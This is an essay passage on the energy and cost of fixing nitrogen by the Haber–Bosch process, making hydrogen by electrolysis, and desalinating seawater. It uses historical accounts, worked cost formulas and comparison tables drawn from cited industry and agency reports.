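Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, ran his apparatus for about five hours in front of two chemists from the company BASF on 2 July 1909. BASF's head of laboratories exclaimed "One hundred atmospheres!" at the pressure Haber wanted (Smil, 1999). A vessel at only seven atmospheres had blown up the day before. Carl Bosch, who ran the company's nitrogen research, knew the steel industry and thought the risk worth taking.

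Bosch needed his training as a metallurgist. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) lists three problems: obtaining cheap hydrogen, finding a durable catalyst and building a vessel that could hold the gas. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, but the world had only a few kilograms of it. BASF bought this supply and kept looking for alternatives. Its chemists found that iron mixed with small amounts of other substances worked well and was cheap. They ran 24 small test reactors day and night for years, and the tests to find and improve such catalysts eventually numbered about 20,000.

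The reaction vessel was harder to develop. The first two production tubes, with steel walls 3 centimetres thick, burst after 80 hours. Under a microscope, Bosch saw that hot hydrogen had entered the steel and removed the carbon that gave it its strength. No metal he tried kept the hydrogen out, so he gave the tube a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong outer jacket with small holes drilled through it. Hydrogen seeped through the lining and escaped through the holes before it could build up pressure and attack the jacket. The lining became brittle, but the jacket held it in place.

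Commercial production began on 9 September 1913, little more than four years after Haber's demonstration.

### How close plants are to the minimum

The table compares the energy use of different routes on one scale. The electric arc makes nitric acid instead of ammonia, so its figure is the energy needed to fix the same amount of nitrogen. The present-day figures for ammonia plants come from the IEA's *Ammonia Technology Roadmap* (2021), and those for the arc and the minimum are converted from Rouwenhorst and colleagues.

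| Route | Gigajoules per tonne of ammonia |
|---|---|
| Electric arc, early twentieth century | 141 to 182 |
| First Haber–Bosch plants, using coke | roughly 80 to 100 |
| World average around 2020 | 41 |
| Best coal plants | 36 |
| Best natural gas plants | 28 |
| Thermodynamic minimum, from water and nitrogen | 20.5 |

Over a century, engineers cut the energy use of the best plants by about two-thirds, but they can't repeat that saving. Even a perfect plant would use only 27% less energy than today's best gas plants. Of the theoretical minimum of 20.5 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, about 19 remain in the ammonia as chemical energy that burning it would release, and no catalyst can reduce that part.

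The average plant has more room to improve, because many plants are old and most Chinese ones run on coal. But even in its two scenarios with strong climate policies, the IEA expects average energy use per tonne to fall by only about 25% by 2050.

Making nitrogen fertiliser from air takes little energy for what it provides. Ammonia production uses about 8.6 exajoules a year, or 2% of the world's final energy. That is about 35 watts per person, a third of what an adult's body uses, and it includes the energy used for the 30% of ammonia that goes into explosives, plastics and other products.

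### Cheap energy or better chemistry?

The Norwegians Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde put Crookes's electric arc into industrial use. In 1903 they began blowing air through an arc spread out by a magnet, and they soon had factories running on some of the cheapest hydropower in the world. By 1928 the process was drawing 239 megawatts and fixing 38,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, but it was already obsolete.

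Rouwenhorst and colleagues give four reasons why Haber–Bosch replaced the electric arc process. Coal and gas became cheap, and the arc process used about five times as much energy as Haber–Bosch does today, cost more to build and needed more expensive maintenance. Only 1 or 2% of the gas leaving the arc was nitric oxide, so the factories needed enormous towers to absorb it in water. By a 1922 estimate, the towers made up over 40% of the capital cost.

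In theory, the arc process needed only about 5 gigajoules to join oxygen to the nitrogen contained in a tonne of ammonia, a quarter of the minimum for making that ammonia from water. In practice, it used around 30 times as much, because it heated all the air to thousands of degrees to make a little of it react. Nobody had a catalyst that could make nitrogen and oxygen combine at a moderate temperature. A thermodynamic minimum is therefore a poor guide to which substitute will succeed.

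The Norwegian owners then kept the hydropower but replaced the arcs with a Haber–Bosch plant, using the electricity to split water for hydrogen. This comes close to a controlled experiment, because the source of power stayed the same. Cheap fossil fuel can't explain the switch, since the new plant used none. The advantage came from the catalyst and the high-pressure vessel.

The price of energy still matters. Fixing the world's present 160 million tonnes of nitrogen with arcs alone would take 7,600 to 9,800 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter to a third of all the electricity the world now uses. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to fix the nitrogen in a tonne of ammonia would cost $2,000 to $2,500, several times the usual price of ammonia. At the 1 cent that Weinberg hoped for, it would cost $400 to $500, and the arc might have survived. Very cheap energy can thus make up for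 an inefficient process. But chemists and metallurgists solved the problem at existing energy prices, so the precedent is weaker support than it first appears for the view that energy is the only resource that matters.

### How many people the process feeds

People often say that Haber–Bosch nitrogen feeds half of humanity. Smil reached a similar figure by adding up the sources of crop nitrogen. Bacteria, deposits from the air, and recycled manure and crop residues supply about half of what the world's crops need, and synthetic fertiliser supplies the rest. Crops, and animals that eat crops, provide almost nine-tenths of the protein in people's food, so about 45% of that protein depends on synthetic fertiliser. Smil's own figure for 1999 was a little lower, almost two-fifths of the world's population, presumably because people in rich countries could eat less meat without going hungry.

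A different method compares the actual population with the one that farmland could have supported without the process. Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimates that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. He assumes that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000 even without the extra nitrogen. A rough version of the calculation is

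share fed by the process = 1 − (1.9 × 1.2) ÷ 4.3 = 47%,

which is close to his published estimate of 48% for 2008.

The 20% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If other improvements would have raised productivity by 50%, the same calculation gives 34%. Such shares also cannot be added together, because several inputs can each be essential to the same output, as with the aluminium smelter. The short-stemmed wheats that Weinberg counted on needed both nitrogen and water, so a similar calculation for plant breeding or irrigation would include many of the same people.

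People could manage with much less nitrogen fertiliser by changing their diets and spreading it more carefully, so a shortage would not necessarily starve half of humanity. In 2005, farms used about 100 million tonnes of Haber–Bosch nitrogen, but the food people ate contained only 17 million. Livestock and waste each account for part of the difference. Smil thinks, however, that even the most thorough recycling and the widest planting of legumes could not supply enough nitrogen for populous countries with little land, such as Egypt or Indonesia.

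### Where the rest of the nitrogen goes

Nitrogen fertiliser became cheap enough for farmers to waste. According to Erisman, the world's cereal harvest in 1960 contained about 80% as much nitrogen as farmers applied, but by 2000 it contained only about 30%. Some of the nitrogen that escapes turns back into harmless nitrogen gas. The rest moves through air and water, where one atom can do several kinds of damage. Rivers now carry twice as much fixed nitrogen to the coast as they did before industrialisation, which causes algal blooms. In large regions, more than 10 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare falls from the air each year, compared with half a kilogram or less under natural conditions, and wild plants adapted to poor soil disappear.

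Soil microbes also turn some fertiliser into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 270 times as powerful as carbon dioxide over a century. The IEA estimates that 70% or more of the greenhouse gas emissions from nitrogen fertiliser occur during and after its use on fields. Running ammonia factories entirely on clean energy would not reduce those emissions. However, higher yields let farmers feed people from less land, which has kept some forests and grasslands from being turned into cropland.

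More careful farming could reduce these losses a good deal, and it takes knowledge and effort more than energy. Erisman thought nitrogen efficiency could improve by 50% over a century, but he expected a growing population, more meat and more biofuels to use up the savings.

### From Chilean nitrate to natural gas

Running out of nitrogen is no longer a common concern, but farmers worry about the price of natural gas, which is both the raw material and the fuel for over 70% of the world's ammonia.

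The best gas-fed plants use 28 gigajoules of gas, or about 26.5 million British thermal units (Btu), to make a tonne of ammonia. At the 2025 American average price of $3.44 per million Btu, that gas cost about $90, and the ammonia sold for roughly $500. In late October 2026, European gas rose above $33 per million Btu, according to Fertilizer International (2026). At that price, even one of the best plants would have spent $880 on gas to make a tonne of ammonia that sold for $710 to $730. By then, companies had cut about a third of Europe's ammonia production and buyers were relying on imports.

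Prices have moved this way before. On the American Gulf Coast, ammonia rose from $245 to $603 per short ton during 2021, and the U.S. Geological Survey's *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia* (2022) attributes higher ammonia prices that year to expensive gas. Brioche reports that the average reached $1,070 in 2022 and fell to $470 in 2023. Unlike the permanent loss of a deposit that Crookes feared, dependence on gas causes sharp but temporary shortages, which hurt most where farmers can least afford to pay.

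Fertiliser production depends less tightly on natural gas than it once did on Chilean nitrate. Chile had the only nitrate deposits large enough to matter, whereas many countries have gas, and those without it can get hydrogen from another source. China makes about 30% of the world's ammonia, mostly from coal. Norwegian factories made hydrogen by electrolysing water a century ago, and any country with enough cheap power could do the same.

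## Hydrogen from water and electricity

Very few countries make hydrogen by electrolysis on a large scale, mainly because of the cost. According to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026*, the world used just over 100 million tonnes of hydrogen in 2025, nearly all of it in oil refineries and factories. Slightly less than 1 million tonnes was low-emissions hydrogen, which includes hydrogen made from fossil fuels with carbon capture as well as hydrogen made with clean electricity.

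### How an electrolyser works

An electrolyser is a stack of cells, each with two electrodes and a thin barrier between them. In an alkaline electrolyser, the oldest type, the cells contain a strong solution of potassium hydroxide. A power supply pushes electrons into one electrode, where water splits into hydrogen gas and hydroxide ions. The ions pass through the barrier to the other electrode, where they give up their electrons and turn into oxygen and water. The barrier keeps the two gases apart, because a mixture of them can explode. The overall reaction is

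2H₂O → 2H₂ + O₂.

Making a kilogram of hydrogen by splitting water takes at least 39.4 kilowatt-hours of energy. At room temperature, 32.7 of these have to be electricity, while the other 6.7 can be heat. The reaction also uses 9 litres of water. Producing that water from seawater takes only about a thousandth as much electricity as splitting it.

Each molecule of hydrogen needs two electrons, so the charge per kilogram is fixed and the energy depends only on the voltage:

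electricity per kilogram = 26.6 kilowatt-hours × volts per cell.

The minimum of 32.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen corresponds to 1.23 volts. Real cells need about 1.85 volts, because the solution resists the current, bubbles cover part of the electrodes, and the reactions need extra voltage to run at a useful speed. At that voltage, a kilogram takes 49 kilowatt-hours. Pumps, power converters and gas dryers bring the total to about 52.

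| Type | Temperature | Typical electricity use per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Alkaline | 70 to 90 °C | 50 to 55 kilowatt-hours |
| Membrane | 50 to 80 °C | 50 to 58 kilowatt-hours |
| Solid-oxide | 700 to 850 °C | 38 to 42 kilowatt-hours, plus steam |

A membrane electrolyser replaces the alkaline solution with a plastic film that conducts hydrogen ions. The machine is compact and adjusts quickly to changes in wind or sunshine. But the film is acidic enough to corrode cheap metals, so the electrodes need platinum and iridium rather than the nickel used in alkaline machines. The world mines only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year.

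Solid-oxide electrolysers split steam using a ceramic that conducts oxygen ions. They need less electricity than electrolysers that split liquid water because heat has already boiled the water, which makes them attractive near factories with spare steam. However, the high temperature wears out their cells sooner, and few companies make these electrolysers.

Better engineering can't reduce the electricity used in electrolysis by much. A perfectly efficient electrolyser that got all its energy from electricity would need 39.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, a quarter less than a typical plant uses now.

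### What a kilogram costs

The cost formula for substitutes applies here with the capital cost written out:

cost per kilogram = *e* × *p* + (*c* × *K*) ÷ (8,760 × *f* ÷ *e*),

where *e* is the electricity used per kilogram, *p* is its price per kilowatt-hour, *K* is the cost of an installed electrolyser per kilowatt, *c* is the share of that cost the owner has to recover each year, and *f* is the capacity factor. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the last bracket is the number of kilograms that one kilowatt of equipment produces annually.

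Suppose *e* is 52 kilowatt-hours and *c* is 12%, which covers interest, repayment and maintenance. For *K*, the IEA uses $2,200 per kilowatt outside China and $820 in China.

A plant outside China that runs on solar power at 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for a quarter of the year would spend 52 × $0.025 = $1.30 on electricity per kilogram of hydrogen. Each kilowatt of equipment produces 8,760 × 0.25 ÷ 52 = 42 kilograms a year and has to earn 12% of $2,200, or $264. That adds $6.27 per kilogram, for a total of $7.57. The table compares this with steady power at 6 cents and with free surplus power available for a tenth of the year.

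| Power supply | Electricity cost per kilogram | Total with a $2,200 electrolyser | Total with an $820 electrolyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, 2.5 cents, 25% of the time | $1.30 | $7.57 | $3.64 |
| Steady, 6 cents, 90% of the time | $3.12 | $4.86 | $3.77 |
| Surplus, free, 10% of the time | $0 | $15.67 | $5.84 |

Steady power costs more than twice as much as solar power, but with the expensive electrolyser it makes much cheaper hydrogen. With the Chinese electrolyser, hydrogen costs almost the same from either source.

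Hydrogen made only when electricity is free would be the most expensive of all, because the equipment would stand idle for nine-tenths of the year. Power prices sometimes fall to zero when there is more wind or sunshine than the grid can use, and people often suggest making hydrogen at those times. To produce it at $2 per kilogram, the owner would need an electrolyser that cost less than about $280 per kilowatt to install. If enough owners tried this, they would also bid against each other for the power, and it would stop being free.

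### The competition from natural gas

According to the IEA, hydrogen from fossil fuels without carbon capture cost from under $1 to over $4 per kilogram in 2025, and was cheapest in North America and the Middle East. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost from a little over $3 to well above $10 per kilogram, and only China could reach the low end. In 1967, Weinberg hoped for electrolytic hydrogen at 20 cents per thousand cubic feet, or about 80 cents per kilogram in today's money.

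Where gas is very cheap, electrolysis could not compete with hydrogen made from gas even if the equipment were free. The cheapest solar power in the IEA's figures for 2025 costs 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity alone would cost $1.20 per kilogram of hydrogen.

Renewable hydrogen is closer to competing with hydrogen made from gas in countries that import their gas. The IEA expects the best European sites to produce renewable hydrogen for $3.50 per kilogram by 2030, which would match the cost of hydrogen made from gas priced at $60 per megawatt-hour. European gas cost almost twice that in late October 2026, which would put hydrogen made from it at roughly $6 per kilogram.

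A price spike is rarely enough reason to build a plant that has to pay for itself over decades. Hydrogen from gas in Europe averaged more than $9 per kilogram in 2022, but only $2.30 over the past 15 years. The IEA's $3.50 is about 50% too expensive to match that longer average.

### Ammonia, steel and jet fuel

Ammonia is 17.8% hydrogen by weight, so a tonne of ammonia requires 178 kilograms of hydrogen. Producing that hydrogen by electrolysis takes 9.3 megawatt-hours of electricity, at 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Separating nitrogen from air and compressing the gases bring the total to about 10 megawatt-hours.

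Hydrogen can also replace the coal that steelmakers use to remove oxygen from iron ore. The reaction is

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O,

which takes 54 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of iron. An electric furnace then melts the iron.

A plant makes jet fuel by combining hydrogen with carbon dioxide. Two-thirds of the hydrogen is used only to remove the oxygen as water, which is why making the fuel takes so much electricity. The table gives approximate figures. Its last column assumes 190 million tonnes of ammonia, 1.4 billion tonnes of iron and 300 million tonnes of jet fuel a year.

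| Product | Electricity per tonne (megawatt-hours) | Energy left in the product (megawatt-hours) | Electricity for world production (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 10 | 5.2 | 1,900 |
| Steel from ore | 3.5 | 2 | 4,900 |
| Jet fuel | 25 or more | 12 | 7,500 or more |

Making all the world's ammonia with hydrogen from electrolysis would take about 6% of the roughly 32,000 terawatt-hours that power stations now generate a year. That is about three times the increase in solar output in 2025, so electricity supply would not rule it out. The electrolysers would need a capacity of about 220 gigawatts if they ran 90% of the time, or 800 gigawatts if they ran only on solar power.

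Renewable ammonia is closer in price to conventional ammonia than synthetic jet fuel is to conventional jet fuel. The IEA estimates that renewable ammonia cost at least $800 a tonne in 2025, when ammonia sold for $440 to $700 in north-west Europe. By the end of April 2026 the Hormuz crisis had raised that price to about $910, above the cost of the cheapest renewable ammonia. Synthetic jet fuel cost at least $510 a barrel in 2025, compared with $80 to $110 for conventional jet fuel, and the IEA expects it to still cost $360 in 2030.

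### What companies have built

The world's electrolyser capacity doubled in 2025 to just over 4 gigawatts, with nearly three-quarters of the new capacity in China. Companies have announced about 320 gigawatts for 2030, about 30% less than a year earlier. The IEA considers three-quarters of this announced capacity unlikely or uncertain to be running by then. Companies have made a final decision to invest in only about 28 gigawatts.

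Developers of electrolytic hydrogen projects lack customers who will commit to paying more for it than for hydrogen made from natural gas. Buyers signed agreements for 1.7 million tonnes a year in 2025, but only about a fifth of that volume was firmly contracted. Manufacturing capacity is not the constraint, since factories could make 58 gigawatts of electrolysers a year but made less than 5 in 2025.

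Cancellations have continued in 2026. Plug Power, an American electrolyser maker, wrote off €13.6 million on a 100-megawatt plant in Antwerp (Williams, *Plug Power Cancels 100 MW Antwerp Plant*, 2026). In November, the developer TE H2 withdrew from a large project in southern Chile for economic reasons (Kilgore, *TE H2 Chile Cancels H2 Magallanes Green Hydrogen Project Amid Economic Challenges*, 2026). The projects still moving ahead mostly have a customer that already uses hydrogen or has a clear use for it, such as a refinery or fertiliser producer, according to *Hydrogen's Execution Gap* (Hydrogen Fuel News, 2026).

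Making steel with hydrogen has been difficult. Stegra is building a plant in northern Sweden with more than 700 megawatts of electrolysers, over a third of the capacity Europe was due to add in 2026. It raised €1.4 billion in June (Argus Media, *Stegra closes €1.4bn funding for low-carbon steel plant*, 2026). By October its board had found that finishing the plant would cost significantly more than it had assumed in June (Haas, *Stegra seeks additional capital, appoints new ceo*, 2026). The Swedish government has since hired advisers to examine Stegra's finances (Silva, *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra*, 2026).

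In Germany, Thyssenkrupp is renegotiating the funding of a €3 billion steel plant. Public money covers two-thirds of the cost on condition that the plant uses green hydrogen, which has proved too expensive and hard to obtain, according to Colliander's *Miljardsmäll för grönt stål* (2026).

Ammonia projects have gone better. The Chinese company Envision (2026) reports that its plant at Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, makes 320,000 tonnes of green ammonia a year, and it plans to expand to 1.52 million. Another Chinese producer, SPIC, sent 3,750 tonnes to South Korea in the summer from its wind and solar complex at Da'an, according to Brown's *Hydrogen production milestone* (2026). China Daily's *Landmark green energy shipment by Chinese firm* (2026) calls this the country's largest single export of green ammonia, though it equals less than five days' output at Chifeng's reported rate.

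The largest plant is the $8.5 billion NEOM project on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Construction is complete, and the owners aim to start commercial operation in 2027, according to MEED's *Construction completed on $8.5bn Neom hydrogen project* (2026). The plant should produce up to 1.2 million tonnes of ammonia a year, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *NEOM ammonia marketing and distribution agreement finalised* (2026). Its 2.2 gigawatts of electrolysers would have to run nearly 60% of the time to produce that much, which is possible because the site combines solar power with wind.

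NEOM's cost is almost entirely capital, since sun and wind are free. An annual charge of 12% on the $8.5 billion comes to about $850 per tonne of ammonia, while a charge of 8% comes to about $570. The interest rate may therefore matter as much as any improvement in the electrolysers.

### How cheap could it become?

Optimists expect both parts of the cost to fall substantially. Vernon and Dourado imagine factories making plastics from air, water and electricity, and predict a shortage of carbon. Chinese electrolyser prices give this view some support. By late 2025, manufacturers were offering alkaline stacks for less than $80 per kilowatt, about a quarter of the price elsewhere, and complete equipment packages for $170 to $200 per kilowatt.

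If solar power became cheap enough, simple electrolysers might make cheaper hydrogen than efficient ones. Suppose a simple machine uses 70 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen but costs only $200 per kilowatt to install. Running for a quarter of the year on solar power at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, it would make hydrogen for $1.47 per kilogram, of which $0.70 is for electricity and $0.77 for equipment. The $820-per-kilowatt machine would use less electricity, but its hydrogen would cost $2.86 per kilogram.

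Buildings, pipes, wiring and engineering bring the cost of an installed electrolyser plant in China to between $500 and $1,100 per kilowatt, and these costs fall more slowly than the price of stacks. Some of the low equipment prices are also unsustainable. China's manufacturers can make more than 35 gigawatts of electrolysers a year but received orders for only 4.7 gigawatts in 2025, and the IEA reports that many sell below cost. Some electrolysers have also performed worse than their manufacturers promised.

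Sceptics also point to the cost of storing and moving hydrogen. At ordinary pressure, a kilogram fills about 12 cubic metres. Liquefying that kilogram means cooling it to −253 °C, which takes roughly 10 kilowatt-hours, almost a third of the energy it could supply to a fuel cell or engine. Underground salt caverns can store hydrogen cheaply, but only some regions have suitable salt. Hydrogen can also be made into ammonia, which is much easier to ship, but turning it back into hydrogen wastes more energy, so this option best suits customers who want the ammonia itself.

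Using electricity directly is often more efficient than making hydrogen with it. A battery car delivers about 80 of every 100 kilowatt-hours to its wheels, while a hydrogen car delivers perhaps 25 to 30. California has supported hydrogen cars for 20 years, yet their fuel costs four times as much per mile as petrol, according to Zaremba's *Only 7% of Global Green Hydrogen Capacity Was Finished on Schedule* (2026). A heat pump can supply about three units of heat from one unit of electricity, while a hydrogen boiler supplies less than one.

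While coal plants are still running, clean electricity cuts emissions more by replacing coal power than by making hydrogen. The 52 kilowatt-hours needed to make a kilogram of hydrogen would avoid about 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide if they replaced coal power, but only about 10 if they were used to replace hydrogen made from gas. This difference shrinks as grids become cleaner, and the comparison does not apply to remote deserts with no grid to supply.

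### A replacement for gas as a raw material

These objections are weakest for ammonia, because a battery cannot supply the hydrogen atoms in fertiliser. Electrolysis gets those atoms from water instead of natural gas, but it still needs a source of energy.

The best gas-fed plants use 28 gigajoules of gas per tonne of ammonia, while the electric route uses 36 gigajoules of electricity. A gas power station with an efficiency of 50% would burn 72 gigajoules of gas to generate that electricity. Electrolysis therefore saves gas only when most of the power comes from another source.

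Making hydrogen from water and electricity can be worth paying for in countries that import their fertiliser or gas. Almost 65% of the world's hydrogen comes from natural gas, and the IEA calculates that 27% of this depends on gas from the Middle East. The price of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, doubled between January and May 2026. GH2's *IEA Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026), written by advocates of green hydrogen, argues that producing it could help prevent the next such crisis.

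Morocco, which GH2 uses as an example, imports all its ammonia, 40% of it from the Middle East. It has recently bought 1.5 to 2 million tonnes a year. Making that much by electrolysis would take 15 to 20 terawatt-hours of electricity, at least a third of what the country now generates.

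## Fresh water from the sea

Desalination takes very little energy per tonne of product. A good plant uses about 3 kilowatt-hours to make a tonne (one cubic metre) of fresh water, while making a tonne of ammonia from air and water takes about 10,000. But people use about 20,000 times as much water as ammonia, and most of the water goes to farms, many of which grow crops that sell for little.

### How reverse osmosis works

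The first large desalination plants boiled seawater and condensed the steam. Ramey (1965), in *Nuclear Desalination*, expected reactors to make this a proven way of supplying cities by the mid-1970s. But reverse osmosis, which pushes seawater through a membrane that holds back salt, overtook distillation. According to the IEA's *Wired for water*, distillation can use ten times as much energy, and membrane plants now make up more than 80% of the world's capacity.

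When such a membrane separates fresh water from seawater, water flows towards the salty side, a process called osmosis. Pressing on the seawater slows the flow, and the pressure that just stops it is the osmotic pressure. For ordinary seawater, this is about 2.8 million pascals, or 28 times atmospheric pressure. Under any higher pressure, water flows the other way and leaves its salt behind. Modern membranes use a plastic film about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, which stops more than 99.5% of the salt.

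The minimum energy follows from the osmotic pressure, because pushing a volume of water against a pressure takes energy equal to the pressure times the volume:

2.8 million pascals × 1 cubic metre = 2.8 million joules = 0.78 kilowatt-hours.

London South Bank University gets 0.72 kilowatt-hours from a slightly lower osmotic pressure. Either figure applies only if the plant takes a little fresh water from a lot of seawater. As it takes more, the remaining water gets saltier and harder to push through. Once a share *x* of the water has gone, the rest is 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) times as salty, and its osmotic pressure has risen by about the same factor. Adding up the work until the plant has recovered a share *r* of the water gives

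minimum energy per cubic metre = *P* × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *r*)) ÷ *r*,

where *P* is the osmotic pressure of the original seawater. For a plant that recovers half the water, this is 0.78 × 0.693 ÷ 0.5 = 1.08 kilowatt-hours. Elimelech and Phillip (2011), in *The Future of Seawater Desalination*, calculate 1.06 for the same case. Most plants recover around half, although a lower share would reduce the minimum, because they have to pump and clean all the seawater they take in.

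### Why good plants use about three times the minimum

The formula assumes that the pressure rises gradually as the water gets saltier. In a real plant, one pump sets one pressure for a whole row of membranes, as *A concise tutorial review of reverse osmosis and electrodialysis* (2021) explains. That pressure must be high enough for the brine at the far end, which is twice as salty as seawater, so it is higher than necessary everywhere else. Even with perfect pumps, this raises the energy needed to 2 × 0.78 = 1.56 kilowatt-hours.

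| Case | Kilowatt-hours per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| Minimum, recovering very little of the water | 0.8 |
| Minimum, recovering half | 1.1 |
| Perfect equipment, two pressure stages | 1.3 |
| Perfect equipment, one pressure stage | 1.6 |
| Removing the salt in a well-designed plant | about 2 |
| Whole plant, typical of good modern designs | 3 to 4 |

Plants came this close to the ideal partly by reusing pressure. The brine leaves the membranes still under high pressure, and releasing it would waste about half the energy the main pump uses. Energy recovery devices transfer this pressure to the incoming seawater.

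Better membranes would save little more energy. Elimelech and Phillip found that plants already run at pressures only 10 to 20% above the osmotic pressure of their brine. A membrane that let water through more easily would allow a smaller plant, but it would still have to operate above that osmotic pressure. A second stage would save up to 0.28 kilowatt-hours, though the extra pump and pipes might cost more than the electricity saved.

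Taking in seawater, cleaning it, treating the fresh water and discharging the brine together use more than 1 kilowatt-hour. Most of this energy goes into cleaning the seawater, because silt and microbes would otherwise clog the membranes. Chlorine would kill the microbes, but it damages the plastic membranes. Elimelech and Phillip therefore wanted researchers to concentrate on membranes that do not clog.

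David Warsinger, an engineer at Purdue University, thinks the salt removal itself can be made to use even less energy. In his batch process, a plant treats a fixed quantity of seawater and raises the pressure as the water becomes saltier, which keeps the pressure closer to the minimum needed. Purdue University's *Batch design cuts excess energy consumption in reverse osmosis desalination by 82%* describes his team's study of 39 plants. The team calculated that the best existing methods could save 69% of the energy that plants use above the minimum, and future batch designs 82%. A plant that now uses 3.5 kilowatt-hours would then use about 1.8 with the existing methods or 1.5 with the batch designs. These figures come from models, and the team is still testing the designs on a small scale.

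Menon's *Saudi Arabia sets new world record for lowest desalination energy use* reports that a plant in Yanbu used 1.55 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre in April 2026, against an earlier record of 1.7 at the Shuaibah 5 plant. According to Daleel's *Saudi Water Innovation Sets New Guinness World Records*, the 1.7 covered only the removal of salt, and the whole Shuaibah plant used 2.34. That is still well below the usual range for a whole plant. The Yanbu figure probably covers only salt removal too, since it is about what perfect equipment with one pressure stage would use to recover half the seawater as fresh water.

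### What a cubic metre costs

The price of desalinated water in the Gulf fell from $5 per cubic metre in the 1980s to between $0.40 and $0.50 in recent projects, according to the World Bank's *The GCC's Journey Towards Water Security*. A few bids have been lower. In 2023 the Saudi company ACWA Power bid $0.365 per cubic metre to build and run a plant at Hassyan in Dubai. Dubai Media Office's *DEWA selects Preferred Bidder for Phase 1* puts the investment at $914 million for a capacity of 180 million imperial gallons (about 818,000 cubic metres) a day.

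If the plant runs all year, it will make 299 million cubic metres, so each cubic metre of annual output requires $3.06 of investment. The table gives a rough breakdown of the price, assuming the owner must recover 8% of the investment each year and the plant uses 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, at 2.5 cents each. The last row is the rest of the bid.

| Part of the price | Cents per cubic metre | Share |
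|---|---|---|
| Capital | 24.5 | 67% |
| Electricity | 7.5 | 21% |
| Membranes, chemicals, staff and everything else | 4.5 | 12% |

Free electricity would therefore cut the price by only a fifth, to 29 cents. Lowering the annual charge from 8% to 6% would save nearly as much, 6 cents. An earlier bid for a smaller plant at Hassyan was cheaper than the later one, at 27.7 cents (DEWA, 2020), perhaps partly because interest rates rose steeply between the two bids.

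Energy makes up a larger share of the price of water where electricity is expensive. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would make up 38% of the price at the same plant, in line with Lienhard's estimate of 30 to 40%. EcoMENA's *Economics of Desalination and Local Integration* gives a range of 30 to 50%. But plants that pay more for electricity often pay more for capital as well. Almar Water Solutions' *Desalination technologies and economics capex and opex* (2022) puts the average cost at Mediterranean plants at 98 cents, of which only 35 cents is for operation and maintenance, including electricity.

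The price of desalinated water may not fall much further. S&P Global's *Water Scarcity in the Middle East* (2022) predicted that cheaper solar power would keep reducing it, and noted that renewable electricity in Saudi Arabia cost close to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. But at that price, electricity adds only 3 cents to the cost of a cubic metre, so cheaper power would save little. In June 2026, the trade magazine MEED ran the headline *Water tariffs may be nearing their floor*.

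### The water in a tonne of wheat

Growing a tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 cubic metres of water, which is also what Weinberg's figures imply. If all of it came from the Hassyan plant, the water would cost $365, more than the wheat itself, which has sold for roughly $250 a tonne in recent years. The water would still cost $290 if the plant's electricity were free, and it would cost $980 at the Mediterranean average.

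These prices are for water at the plant, and crops may need purer water than people do. Some of the boron in seawater gets through the membranes, and it harms many crops at concentrations that are safe for people to drink. Elimelech and Phillip note that desalination plants supplying farms often have to pass some or all of their water through membranes again, which requires more energy and investment.

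The same water looks much cheaper as part of one person's budget. About three-quarters of a kilogram of wheat provides 2,500 kilocalories, enough for an adult for a day. Growing it takes 0.75 cubic metres of water. A desalination plant can produce that much with a little over 2 kilowatt-hours, less energy than the grain contains, for about 27 cents, or about $100 a year. Most people in rich countries would hardly notice the cost, but it would take nearly a tenth of the income of someone living on $3 a day.

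The cheapest Gulf plants have more or less reached Weinberg's target for water of 25 to 38 cents per cubic metre in today's money, without using his reactors. Wheat farmers still don't buy the plants' water, partly because the price of wheat has fallen too. In 1967 wheat sold for around $1.50 a bushel, which is over $500 a tonne in today's money, so farmers now have about half as much to spend on growing each tonne.

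### Supplying the whole world

People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, and farms take about 70% of it, according to the IEA. Desalination supplies less than 1%. The table shows the electricity and money needed to desalinate much more, at 3 kilowatt-hours and 36.5 cents per cubic metre. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) gives world electricity demand in 2025 as 31,779 terawatt-hours.

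| Water to replace | Cubic kilometres a year | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Share of world electricity demand | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All farm withdrawals | 2,800 | 8,400 | 26% | $1.0 trillion |
| All withdrawals | 4,000 | 12,000 | 38% | $1.5 trillion |
| Only the water that users don't return | 1,500 | 4,500 | 14% | $0.5 trillion |

The last row is there because much of the water people withdraw drains back into rivers and aquifers, where others can use it again.

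Desalinating all farm water would take about as much electricity as ten years of growth in world demand at the 2025 rate of 849 terawatt-hours a year. Building the plants would be a bigger obstacle. Enough plants to replace all water withdrawals would cost $12 trillion to build at the price of Dubai's Hassyan plant, and very few places can build as cheaply as Dubai. The 2011 Practical Ethics estimate of $2 trillion a year for the water was therefore reasonable as a price at the coast.

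Most farms are away from the coast, so desalinated water would have to be pumped to them. A pump that is 80% efficient uses about 0.34 kilowatt-hours to lift a cubic metre by 100 metres. Overcoming friction in a large pipeline takes about as much energy per 100 kilometres as a 100-metre climb, although wide canals lose much less. Riyadh, the Saudi capital, is some 400 kilometres from the Gulf and 600 metres above it. Pumping a cubic metre of water there takes about 2 kilowatt-hours for the climb and 1.4 for the distance, together more than a good plant uses to desalinate it.

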